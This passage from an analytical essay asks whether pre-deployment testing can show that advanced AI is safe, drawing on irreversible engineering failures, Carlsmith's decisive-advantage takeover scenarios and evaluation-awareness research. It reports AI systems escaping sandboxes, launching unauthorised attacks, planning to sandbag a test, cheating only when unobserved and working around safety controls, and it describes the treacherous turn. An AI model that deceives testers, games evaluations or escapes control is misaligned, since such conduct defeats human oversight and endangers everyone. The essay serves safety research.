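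Defenders of the idea reply that human brains have hardly changed in 2,000 years, and that love and empathy still work in a world full of technology. This is some evidence that a good design could survive a change of surroundings. But people still can't copy themselves or rewrite their own brains. An AI system that left a magical village for the real world might discover it could do both, and it might also have far more computing power than the simulation could provide. Testers could make the simulated world more realistic to cover such cases, but then they would have to include computers, which would give the system clues about its situation and perhaps a way out.

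Keeping a test sealed is difficult in practice too. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. Unlike the inhabitants of Cannell's worlds, those agents knew a lot about computers, so the incidents don't directly test his proposal.

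Testers already use a more modest kind of simulated world. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated the whole computer environment, so the tested model could not affect a real machine. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Some were *supply-chain attacks*, which reach a target through software or suppliers the target relies on. The institute knew to look for this behaviour because AI systems had attacked real targets during earlier tests.

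## Failures that cannot be undone

If tests can't cover everything a general system might do, some of its failures will first appear in use. The second premise of the argument is that a self-driving car's failures are local and recoverable, which is why people can tolerate them. These are separate properties, because a failure can spread around the world and still be easy to correct, or it can leave a single machine beyond repair.

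### Reach and irreversibility

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers. The update crashed about 8.5 million of them, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew it in less than an hour and a half. Many of the computers could not run long enough to download a correction, so staff had to go to them and delete the faulty file by hand, but nearly all the machines were running again within two weeks.

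| Failure | Reach | Can people recover? |
|---|---|---|
| A fatal car crash | Local | The victim can't, but others can correct the fault |
| The CrowdStrike update | Worldwide, in one kind of software | Yes, and they did within two weeks |
| The loss of a space probe | One mission | The mission can't, but engineers can build another probe |
| An AI takeover | Worldwide | No |

A failure can be final for one group but not for another. In *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky notes that a lost Mars probe was the only chance for the scientists who had staked their careers on it, but humanity could try again. The argument about testing concerns failures that nobody can correct.

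The argument depends more on whether a failure can be undone than on how far it spreads. If a superintelligent system failed in every country at once, but people could always switch it off and restore whatever it had damaged, the failure might be extremely expensive, but developers could still learn from it and repair the system. If the system killed everyone inside one sealed building, the deaths would be irreversible, but people outside could investigate and build the next system differently.

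How far a failure reaches matters because it can leave nobody outside it, and because it can make a system impossible to withdraw. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagines an AI program that spreads like a computer virus, so that people could get rid of it only by searching every computer on Earth with enough memory to run it. Such a program might not kill anyone, but its spread would make it permanent. If it also interfered with attempts to remove it, people could lose the ability to correct anything else it did.

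A failure can also be partly irreversible. Another commenter points out that the founders of a failing company can usually try something else, but with less money and a worse reputation. Similarly, a failure that leaves survivors can still make the next attempt much harder.

### The arithmetic of ruin

Suppose that each version of a product has some chance of a serious failure. Call this chance *p* for the first version, and let *L* be the cost of a failure. Engineers study what went wrong, or nearly went wrong, and their repairs halve the chance of failure in each new version. The expected loss is then *pL* from the first version, *pL*/2 from the next, *pL*/4 from the one after that, and so on. However many versions they release, the total expected loss is at most

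*pL* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2*pL*.

For example, if the first version has a 10% chance of a failure costing $50 million, the expected loss over all versions never exceeds $10 million.

If the first failure ends everything, nobody is left to make a repair. Unless people find some other way to reduce the risk, it stays at *p* each time, and the chance of surviving *n* tries is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each try carries a 1% risk of ruin, the chance of surviving 100 tries is 37%, 300 tries 5%, and 1,000 tries about 1 in 23,000. Any constant risk, however small, leads to ruin if people take it often enough. Yudkowsky compares this to gambler's ruin, in which a gambler who runs out of money can't place another bet.

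The contrast is just as clear if engineers make repairs only after a failure. If the risk starts at 1% per try and each repair halves it, they would wait an average of 100 tries for the first failure, another 200 for the second and another 400 for the third. The tenth failure would come after about 102,000 tries on average. If the first failure were fatal, they would last about 100 tries on average.

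Ruin is not inevitable, though, because people can sometimes reduce a fatal risk before it causes a failure. They might do this by studying harmless failures or by understanding the system better. If they halved the risk after every try, they would have about a 98% chance of never suffering a fatal failure if the risk started at 1%, and about an 81% chance if it started at 10%. The chance of avoiding ruin therefore depends on how high the risk is at the first try and how quickly it falls afterwards.

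### The first critical try

This kind of risk begins with what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try". Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* quotes a 2022 passage in which Yudkowsky describes this as the first time people operate an AI system at a "dangerous" level of intelligence, where an unaligned system would kill everyone. His examples include a system that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks, and a system that can manipulate people and has any way of communicating with them.

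He does not think the problem is too hard for people to solve, but he is concerned that they can't go back and try again after a disaster. If they could go back four years each time, he expects they would find out within a century which ideas worked.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay distinguishes the two adjectives in "first critical try". A try is "critical" if failure would be unacceptable, and "first" to the degree that it differs in important ways from everything before it. The first rocket to reach orbit had to work in conditions that no earlier rocket had met. Launching a capsule identical to ten that had already carried astronauts safely to the space station would be much less of a first try, even with a new crew. Developers could therefore reduce the danger either by making earlier tries more similar to the critical one or by making failure less harmful.

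Yudkowsky wrote the 2026 essay partly because he thought people had misread the phrase to mean that any mistake would be fatal. He means that the project as a whole gets one chance even if many of its parts get several, just as a company can go bankrupt only once even if it can redesign a shoe many times.

His main historical example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began to build along its borders in 1929. French commanders had left gaps, including one at the Ardennes forest, where they expected the trees and French aircraft to slow an invading army long enough to bring up troops. In May 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes faster than the French had calculated, and France fell. The French army fought many separate battles and could have learned from each, but it could not rebuild its defences before the war was lost. Allies who were still fighting later helped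 liberate France, but a failure that was irreversible for everyone would leave no such allies.

### Viking 1

Yudkowsky also uses two space probes to show why a plan for repairs does not remove the problem. NASA's Viking 1 landed on Mars in July 1976 and was still sending back pictures and weather readings six years later. Nobody could go to Mars to repair it, but engineers could send it new instructions by radio.

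By January 1982, three of the Viking lander's four batteries had lost much of their capacity. Battery experts reviewed the problem that August and recommended a new way of charging them. Engineers sent the new instructions on 19 November, but the lander's next transmission never arrived (Mudgway, 1983, *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*).

Mission staff at first suspected that a low-voltage switch had tripped. Within a week they discovered that they had written the new battery settings over the part of the computer's memory that kept the main antenna pointing at Earth. Staff normally checked the bit pattern of each command before sending it, but such a check can only catch typing errors, not a mistaken instruction that has been copied accurately.

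The lander had two radio receivers, but one had already failed, and the other worked only through the main antenna. In case the remaining receiver failed too, engineers had installed a program in January 1982 that would start a transmission automatically after about eight weeks without contact from Earth. That program used the same antenna, so the update disabled both the ordinary radio link and the emergency one.

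For three months the engineers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing, and sent commands at high power, hoping some would get through. They made further mistakes, such as leaving a necessary sequence out of several transmissions. They detected no signal, even when the automatic program should have produced one. Mudgway records other possible faults, including a computer that had switched itself off and an antenna that had stuck, so nobody knows exactly why the rescue failed. In April 1983 the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the mission, announced in *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) that it probably could not restore contact.

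Yudkowsky gets some of the details wrong. He writes that the antenna lost its link to the Viking orbiter, but controllers had shut the orbiter down in August 1980, and the antenna had been pointing at Earth. He also dates the update to 11 November, the day NASA says the lander stopped operating, but in Mudgway's log from the time, the last commands to the lander were sent eight days later. Neither difference affects his point that engineers could update the lander by radio but could not walk up to it and fix it. Once an update cut off radio contact, they had no way to correct the mistake.

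CrowdStrike's update also blocked its own correction, because crashed computers couldn't download one. People recovered from that failure because they could reach the machines.

### Mars Observer

NASA launched Mars Observer on 25 September 1992 and lost contact with it 11 months later, three days before it should have entered orbit around Mars. The spacecraft was carrying out stored commands to pressurise its fuel tanks, which involved opening valves with small explosive charges. The commands first turned off the transmitter to protect the radio equipment from the shock. The transmitter should have come back on after 14 minutes, but nobody ever received another signal.

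The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) considered about 60 explanations and could not prove any of them. Its chairman, Timothy Coffey, told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that there was "no hard evidence to investigate". The Board thought the most probable cause was a leak that let the fuel and oxidiser mix, which makes them ignite. During the long flight, oxidiser could have seeped backwards through two one-way valves and condensed in cold tubing. When high-pressure helium rushed in, it could have pushed the oxidiser into the fuel line, which would have burst. The escaping gas would have sent the spacecraft into a spin.

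Tests after the loss gave this explanation some support. JPL measured leaks through identical valves, and the results implied that one or two grams of oxidiser could have got through in 11 months even if the valves were working normally. The Board calculated that burning only 0.02 grams could heat a centimetre of the titanium tubing by 500°C, and titanium loses almost all its strength above that temperature. But when engineers mixed the chemicals in similar pipes, most trials produced no pressure surge. JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified* describes a separate JPL review that reached the same general conclusions.

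The valves had a good record, but only on Earth-orbiting satellites, where they did not have to prevent leaks for long. On the way to Mars they had to prevent them for 11 months, in the cold and without gravity. The Board criticised this reliance on earlier success, which it found throughout the project. Engineers had treated Mars Observer as a slightly modified version of a proven satellite, although they had changed many of its systems and given it a very different mission.

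Learning from an earlier mission may have contributed to the loss. The original plan was to pressurise the tanks five days after launch, but JPL postponed this until the spacecraft was near Mars. Engineers had seen on the Viking probes that leaking propellants could form salts, which might foul the pressure regulator and cause the tanks to burst. The delay reduced that risk but gave the oxidiser 11 months to seep into the wrong place.

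Some of the precautions also made recovery harder. The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board thought that if the transmitter had stayed on, engineers would very likely have learned the cause, and might have had time to prevent the loss by pressurising the tanks step by step. According to Malin Space Science Systems' *The Loss of Mars Observer*, a fast spin would have triggered the spacecraft's automatic emergency mode, which would have interrupted the stored commands before the transmitter came back on. Controllers later tried to activate a separate radio beacon, but they had already ordered the spacecraft into a protective mode in which the beacon could not start.

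Contact ended while the tanks were being pressurised, nearly three days before the engine was due to fire, whereas Yudkowsky says the explosion happened when the engine restarted. He is right, though, that the engineers understood the relevant physics and chemistry very well and could draw on earlier probes and ground tests. This helped, but the mission still differed from earlier ones.

### How far the comparison goes

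The two cases show that a repair system can fail along with the thing it was supposed to repair, but not how often this happens. Yudkowsky chose probes that failed, and he accepts that a serious engineering process gets most probes to work. Viking 1 received commands successfully for years before one ended contact with it. A good repair system can make irreversible failures much rarer, but it can't repair a fault that disables it.

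The comparison with space probes is also limited because engineers could not reach the probes, which were millions of miles away, whereas AI systems run on computers in buildings that people can enter. An AI system would become as inaccessible as a probe only if it prevented people from shutting it down, copied itself to places they couldn't find, or hid the problem until it was too late. A superintelligent system might be able to do all of these things, while a car's software can do none of them.

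People might also fail to stop a system even though they could. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay counts this as part of what makes a try critical. If a company sees a warning sign but continues because it fears a competitor will overtake it, its off switch makes little difference. Whether people would stop the system depends partly on politics and business, so no engineering test can settle it.

### Any act can be a critical try

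One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked whether there is any extinction problem that people have more than one chance to solve. Nobody can learn from an extinction afterwards, whatever causes it, so having only one chance does not set one extinction risk apart from another. If it were enough to make a risk alarming, every conceivable way for humanity to die out would be equally alarming.

Carlsmith had already addressed this difficulty in 2024. People make a critical try whenever they act on an assumption that would be disastrous if false. His example is taking a sip of bottled water, which assumes the water is safe. The term describes how bad failure would be, so showing that failure is likely requires a separate argument.

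Carlsmith also questions the idea that people must "get it right". He imagines scientists doing a small experiment near a supervolcano who think there is, say, a 10% chance of setting off an eruption that would kill everyone. The volcano may be so stable that no experiment could disturb it, in which case even careless scientists would survive. Similarly, AI developers might be unsure whether a model is *scheming* (pretending to be aligned in order to gain power later). If their training methods happen not to produce scheming, they could release the model safely without having learned how to prevent scheming.

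A developer who saw a 10% chance that a system would kill everyone would be reckless to go ahead, even if the system turned out, by luck, to be harmless. But Carlsmith's point weakens the inference from "nobody knows how to solve this problem" to "disaster will follow", because the problem may not arise.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith uses the idea of a *decisive strategic advantage* to say when a try becomes critical. An AI system or group of systems has this advantage if it could disempower humanity by trying. People are safe from a takeover until then because no attempt could succeed, but afterwards their safety depends on what the systems choose to do.

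Developers may not know when they have reached this point, because there may be no sharp boundary. Each new system might have a slightly better chance of taking over than the last. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage, because people could avoid some more easily than others.

An AI agent has a *unilateral* advantage if it could take over without help from any other agent. Carlsmith counts copies of a model as one agent if they share an origin and work towards the same results in the world, so one agent could be a million copies running in different countries. He thinks people may be able to prevent any one agent from gaining this advantage, and should try. They would have to keep the rest of the world powerful enough to resist any one agent, for example by improving defences as AI improves. This could be very difficult if one system started far ahead or could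 rapidly copy and improve itself.

A group of agents has a *coordination* advantage if its members could take over by working together and are able to coordinate. Carlsmith considers this harder to avoid, because the most obvious way to restrain a powerful AI agent is with other AI agents. A bank might need one to defend it against an AI hacker, and a company might need one to supervise an AI assistant whose work no employee could understand. If only agents B, C and D restrain agent A, nobody may be able to restrain all four if they work together.

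People could reduce this danger by relying less on AI agents as guards. As alternatives, Carlsmith suggests software that does not pursue its own goals, technology whose behaviour people can verify, and fields where defence is easier than attack. People could also try to keep the agents from communicating unsupervised. He doubts this would work for long with highly superintelligent agents, and thinks some group will probably gain a coordination advantage if AI development continues unabated.

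AI agents could also disempower humanity without coordinating. Agent A might escape from a laboratory and spread through computers in one country, and agent B might do the same elsewhere without knowing that A existed. With enough escapes, people could lose control even if the agents were fighting one another. Carlsmith calls this a *correlation* advantage and distinguishes cases by how close together the escapes are. If they were six months apart, people might deal with A before B escaped, but if they were a few days apart, people might not be able to.

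The *short-term correlation* advantage leads to disaster only if many agents seek power at nearly the same time. But it is harder to avoid than a coordination advantage because cutting off communication between the agents does not remove it. The *long-term correlation* advantage exists when people could not recover even from attempts to gain power spread over a long period. It is easier to avoid than the short-term kind because people have time to correct each attempt.

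The chance of a takeover by several AI agents depends on what the agents have in common. Suppose a takeover would require ten agents to seek power in the same month, and each has a 10% chance of doing so. If their choices are independent, the chance that all ten do it is one in 10 billion. If a war raises each agent's chance to 80%, the chance that all ten do it rises to about 11%.

Carlsmith gives several reasons why many agents might act at once. A war or natural disaster could make takeover attempts more likely to succeed. One agent's visible attempt could also encourage others to join it, or to act before people tightened their controls. He quotes a scenario from Paul Christiano in which a few automated systems fail after a shock, their failure makes the shock worse, and more systems then fail.

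A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thinks people could lose meaningful control before any AI system or group of systems could take it by force. For example, companies that left decisions to AI might outcompete those that kept people in charge, until people controlled almost nothing important. Some group of AI systems might gain a decisive strategic advantage only because people had already lost control. If so, guarding against the four kinds of advantage would not be enough.

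### If power stays spread out

One objection to the idea of a first critical try is that power may stay spread out among several superintelligent systems that keep one another in check. If one went wrong, the others might stop it because they benefit from an orderly world. People would then survive and learn from the failure, so no single moment would be critical.

Yudkowsky replies that the scheme itself must work the first time, because if it fails as a whole, everyone dies and nobody can try a better one. He compares it to an aeroplane's wings, which keep the plane in the air without removing its weight. He also expects the scheme to fail, because superintelligent systems could negotiate an agreement that suited them all and would have no need to leave anything for people.

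His reply is right about the scheme as a whole, since if the balance of power collapsed, there might be nobody able to restore it. But a balance of power could still make many otherwise fatal failures recoverable. If three of four guards failed to stop a rogue system and the fourth succeeded, people could find out why the other three had failed.

The benefit of having several guards depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a rogue system must get past four guards to take over, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If their failures are independent, the rogue system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If there is also a 5% chance that all four share the same flaw, its chance rises to about 5%, and adding more guards with that flaw would hardly help. Separately written programs have tended to fail on the same inputs, and many of the AI agents in Vaid's experiments cheated after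 they saw a teammate do it. Both results are reasons not to assume independence by default, though neither proves that superintelligent guards would fail together.

The balance would also have to last. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay expects AI systems to keep building more capable successors with little human involvement. Even if the first systems cared about people, each generation would have to pass that concern on to the next. Another commenter expects several critical tries during a period of rapid AI progress, and points out that two independent tries, each with a one-in-three chance of failure, make disaster more likely than not. A third thinks the danger will recur for only a limited number of rounds, until people can hand over to AI systems that will manage it properly. The chance of surviving ten rounds would be 90% if each carried a 1% risk, and 35% if each carried a 10% risk.

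## Whether good behaviour in a test predicts behaviour with real power

Developers can watch how a system behaves before they give it enough power to do irreversible harm, but they then have to assume that it will behave the same way once it has that power. For self-driving cars, this assumption depends on the test resembling real use and on the car not behaving differently because someone is testing it. Both conditions could fail for a superintelligent system, even if it passed every test.

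### The treacherous turn

Bostrom introduced the problem in 2014 with a story about AI systems that drive trucks and control military drones. Occasionally, a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic or a drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame the systems' poor judgement, engineers build smarter ones, and accidents become rarer. People conclude from good data that AI becomes safer as it becomes smarter.

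Researchers then build a general AI and test it in a sandbox, an environment where it can't affect anything outside. It behaves better as they make it more intelligent. Anyone who still objects looks foolish, because earlier alarms proved false, large industries depend on the technology, and the test results are excellent. The researchers let the system out, and it causes a catastrophe.

The trend in the story is real, since a smarter navigation system makes fewer mistakes about traffic and is therefore safer. But the trend reverses if a system's aims conflict with people's, because more intelligence also makes the system better at pursuing its own aims and at working out that it should wait. Bostrom calls this reversal a *treacherous turn*, in which a system cooperates while it is weak, then acts on its real aims without warning once it is strong enough that opposition would fail.

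In the simplest version, the system plans to deceive people so that they will release it, but Bostrom warns against considering only this version. A system might accept being shut down if it expected its makers to build a successor with similar goals. It could then deliberately malfunction so that the engineers who studied the failure would think they had learned something and trust the next design more. Car makers learn a great deal from investigating failures, but such a system could make investigations misleading as well as tests.

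This can also happen without planned deceit. Suppose an AI system's final goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being pleasant and making money. It gets better at all of these as it becomes more capable, and it passes every test. Eventually it works out how to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which achieves the goal more completely.

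This system had the same goal throughout and never pretended to have another. The tests could not distinguish its goal from what the developers wanted, because both led to the same actions while its options were limited. Proving that a system can't recognise tests would therefore not rule out a treacherous turn. However, if the system thought of the electrodes before it was strong enough to use them, it might hide the idea, which would make this a case of planned deceit.

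### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same difficulty by dividing AI development into "Before" and "After" the point when an AI system becomes powerful enough to kill its developers or to stop them from correcting it. Developers can test their methods thoroughly only Before, but the methods have to work After. Only a system in the After period can see a realistic option of killing everyone.

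They compare this to considering a co-worker, Bob, for the job of national dictator. As a trial, Bob becomes mock dictator of a town and behaves well. But the townspeople are watching him, and they can still beat him up or deny him the real job. He also has no army he could use to intimidate parliament. The trial might expose someone who can't behave for a week, but it reveals little about someone who is patient or has never been seriously tempted.

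Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers with a good enough theory of how an AI system thinks could predict what it would think if it had real power, or create a similar state of mind in the laboratory. But the developers would be relying on the theory to judge whether the two states were similar, and they couldn't fully test the theory until the system really had power. By then the system might have changed a great deal, or built successors that worked differently.

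Newtonian mechanics is an example of a theory that fails outside its tested range. It made excellent predictions for centuries, but it would give wrong answers for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. The only early warnings were small anomalies, such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. The example shows that a very successful theory can fail in new conditions, but not how often this happens. Newtonian mechanics also worked in some conditions that Newton had no way of testing, such as spacecraft flights to the Moon.

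Developers could try to make a weaker AI system believe that it has real power, by giving it a fake chance to take over and training it to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system developers could fool in this way would be less capable than one that could really take over. It would also only have been told about fake weapons, and a system that turns those down might still use a real weapon that it had built and understood in detail.

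The test would still be worth running, even though a gap would remain between it and a situation with real power. A system that took the fake opportunity would reveal a serious fault. Developers would learn less from a refusal, and how much less depends partly on how well lessons from weaker systems transfer to stronger ones.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

A system does not have to be intelligent to behave well only during tests. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and ran the engine in a cleaner mode during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

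The Volkswagen case casts doubt on the premise that cars behave the same under test as on the road. Volkswagen's software only turned sensor readings into engine settings and had no aims of its own, but the company had an incentive to cheat, and its engineers wrote the software to do so. The fact that driving software only turns sensor readings into steering and braking therefore does not rule out cheating.

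*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) lists similar cases. Some smartphones run faster during common performance tests. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges in reviewers' tests, then rejected them after an update that took effect months later.

The same pattern can appear without anyone designing it. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers bred digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. The researchers wanted to exclude organisms that copied too quickly, so they measured the copying rate at particular times. The organisms evolved to copy slowly during those checks and quickly the rest of the time. Organisms that happened to be slow during the checks survived, and of these, the ones that copied quickly at other times left the most descendants. Training that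 rewards an AI model for good test results could favour the same pattern.

This can happen only if somebody or something benefits from a good test result, some signal distinguishes the test from real use, and some process makes the behaviour depend on that signal. That process can be an engineer's design, selection, or the system's own planning. Premise 4 therefore concerns incentives and detection as well as intelligence.

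Waymo also benefits when its taxis do well in tests, so the nature of its software does not by itself show that test results predict how the taxis will behave in real use. Its record on public roads is better evidence, because it includes crashes that happen in real use. Researchers exposed Volkswagen similarly, by comparing emissions measured on the road with laboratory results. Such a comparison would come too late if a system's first serious misbehaviour were irreversible.

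### What tests reveal about a strategic system

Kovařík and colleagues use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to work out what tests can reveal about a system that takes the tests into account. In their example, a company has built an AI coding assistant and thinks there is a 50% chance that it is misaligned and has the goal of planting security flaws in the code it writes. The company gives the assistant 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 real tasks only if it plants no flaws during testing.

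The value of a clean result depends on what a misaligned assistant can tell about its situation.

| Misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes | Flaws in 10,000 tasks if released | Chance that an assistant that passed is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants flaws in 1% of tasks, whatever the situation | 1 in 23,000 | 100 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Can't distinguish tests from real tasks, and chooses its best rate | 37% | 10 | 27% |
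| Is certain that a task is real in 1% of real tasks, and waits for those | 100% | 100 | 50% |
| Always knows which tasks are real | 100% | 10,000 | 50% |

The first row shows how engineers usually reason about a machine. A fault that doesn't change would almost certainly have appeared during 1,000 tests, so a clean result is very reassuring. In the last row, the misaligned assistant behaves perfectly until its release, so the company learns nothing about its aims from the tests.

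In the second row, the assistant must choose one rate of sabotage for tests and real tasks alike. A higher rate plants more flaws after release but makes release less likely. If *r* is the rate and *n* the number of tests, its expected success is proportional to

(1 − *r*)ⁿ × *r*,

which is highest when *r* = 1/(*n* + 1), or about one task in 1,000. The tests help in two ways here. They catch 63% of misaligned assistants, and they make the rest behave well nearly all the time.

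The third row shows that this benefit is fragile. Suppose that a share *Q* of real tasks contains something that could never appear in a test, and that nothing in a test identifies it as one. The assistant can plant flaws only in those real tasks and behave perfectly everywhere else. Under the model's assumptions, this is its best strategy whenever *Q* is above 1/(*n* + 1). With 1,000 tests, *Q* only has to be slightly more than one in 1,001, and with 10,000 tests, about one in 10,000. Extra tests make the assistant more cautious, but they don't make it more likely to reveal itself.

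The result changes if tests often contain clues that they are tests and real tasks never do. An assistant that saw no such clues would infer that the task was probably real and might misbehave, so a realistic test could catch it.

All of this assumes that the company recognises planted flaws. If the assistant can plant flaws that testers miss or take for honest mistakes, it can do so during tests too. A system can also hide an ability by failing on purpose, but it can't fake an ability it lacks, so a genuine success still proves that it can do at least that much.

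Kovařík and colleagues present these models as illustrations and warn against mistaking them for reality. They also discuss people who disagree with them. Some expect companies will always be able to make tests indistinguishable from real use. Others think testing will become useless for superintelligent systems, so research on better tests creates a false sense of safety. Kovařík and colleagues consider the evidence for this last view far from conclusive.

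### Whether current models recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues first measured it systematically in 2025. They showed nine leading models transcripts of AI conversations and tasks, and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The 1,000 transcripts came from 61 sources (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026, *EvalDetectBench*). The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents at work.

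These scores measure how well a model ranks transcripts by how test-like they are. Given one random transcript from a test and one from real use, a model with a score of 0.83 rates the test transcript as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect discrimination would give 1.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models. The models were partly detecting writing style, since which model had produced a real-use transcript explained about 11% of the variation in ratings.

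A score of 0.89 is well above chance but far from the certainty in the table's last row. The score alone doesn't show how dangerous the ability is, because a model's judgements could be uncertain in most situations but certain in a few, and a few were enough in the game-theoretic example.

The experiment also shows only how well models can spot a test when asked. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit, because a model that fails when asked is unlikely to succeed unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

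Models sometimes bring up, unprompted, the possibility that they are being tested. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus wrote during a task that someone might have inserted a sentence "to test if I was paying attention". In one set of tests for scheming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned being tested in up to a third of runs. During the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80%.

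Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026). Neo Research found this, and the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

Counting a model's remarks about being tested misses cases where it recognises a test but doesn't say so. Anthropic looked for such cases in Claude Mythos 5.1 using a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words (*System Card*, 2026). In some transcripts the model appeared to represent the situation as a test, never mentioned it, and behaved well. In others it appeared to regard its surroundings as fake and took an unauthorised action anyway.

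The next version, Mythos 5.2, seems to do this more often. Its internal readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which objects that Anthropic did not report whether the awareness made the choices better or worse. AI tools produced both the readings and the scores, so they are estimates.

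### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

Kovařík and colleagues reproduce an early example in which Claude 3.7 took a biology test after reading that a high score would prevent its release. It planned to give some wrong answers, and answered correctly only because it came to suspect that the real test was whether it would cheat.

An experiment in November 2026 found a larger effect, though *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) calls the experiment very tentative. It put Anthropic's models in a single environment that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a sentence in the instructions described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

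An earlier Anthropic system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, describes a related effect. When researchers suppressed one internal signal associated with being tested, the model's misaligned behaviour increased moderately, to above the normal rate for two other Claude models but still below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the model's good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on the signal. In March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment tests.

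OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they studied how agents on long tasks responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test.

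Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them the test's purpose changed the success rate substantially, and the direction of the change depended on whether the stated purpose was correct. This may be consistent with the Fable 5.2 result, because the sentence in that experiment also revealed what the test measured.

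Tests can therefore make a model look either worse or better than it is. A model might ignore a warning because it thinks that nothing in a simulation matters or that the test is about speed. A developer who relies on such a test may delay a safe model unnecessarily. It is more dangerous when a test makes a model look better than it is, because the developer could then release an unsafe model.

These results don't show that a model behaves well in tests because it plans to seize power later. It might have learned to be careful in situations that resemble its training, or it might be responding to hints about what people want. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company and found no deliberate underperformance or long-term strategic deception. The model did work around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, but apparently to finish a user's task.

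That is some evidence against scheming, though Anthropic warns that a sufficiently clever model could fool its assessment. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models the company had tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

The motive makes little difference to premise 4. If a model behaves differently because someone is testing it, the test is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. The motive matters more for predicting what the model would do with greater power. A model that is careful only out of habit when observed might be ordinarily careless the rest of the time, whereas a model that plans to wait for an opportunity could take over.

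Developers can make tests more like ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers simulated a model's release and found that the model suspected it was being tested about as often in the simulation as in real use, unlike in traditional tests. They also predicted how often models would misbehave after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these predictions were more accurate than estimates from the previous model's real use in 8 of 11 cases. This is useful evidence about ordinary use, but ordinary use doesn't give a model a real chance to take over, which is the situation that concerns Yudkowsky and Soares.

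### Danaher's objection

If a dangerous system would behave well in tests, it is hard to see what could count as evidence that a system is safe. The legal scholar John Danaher develops this objection in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*. He compares Bostrom to sceptical theists, philosophers who defend belief in God against the argument from suffering. Critics point to suffering that seems to serve no purpose, such as that of a deer burned unseen in a forest fire. Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons people can't understand, so suffering that seems pointless may not be.

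This reply can prove too much, because if people can't judge whether suffering serves a greater good, they can't be confident that they should rescue an injured child. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn may raise a similar problem. If an AI system can hide its intelligence as well as its aims, a dangerous one could already exist. He suggests that Google's self-driving car might be biding its time until people release it onto the highways.

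Danaher presents this consequence as absurd. He compares it to the philosopher David Hume's point that no number of past sunrises proves that the sun will rise tomorrow. Hume was right in a sense, but people sensibly ignore his point in daily life. Perhaps they should also ignore the treacherous turn and continue with the careful testing that has worked so far.

Danaher then gives equal space to the opposite argument, that people have no experience of how a superintelligence would reason, so scenarios that seem absurd to them may not be. On this view, if Bostrom is right, people should worry even more than Bostrom does and should stop AI research altogether. Danaher does not choose between the two conclusions, but asks those in the debate to decide how likely a scenario must be before it should influence what people do.

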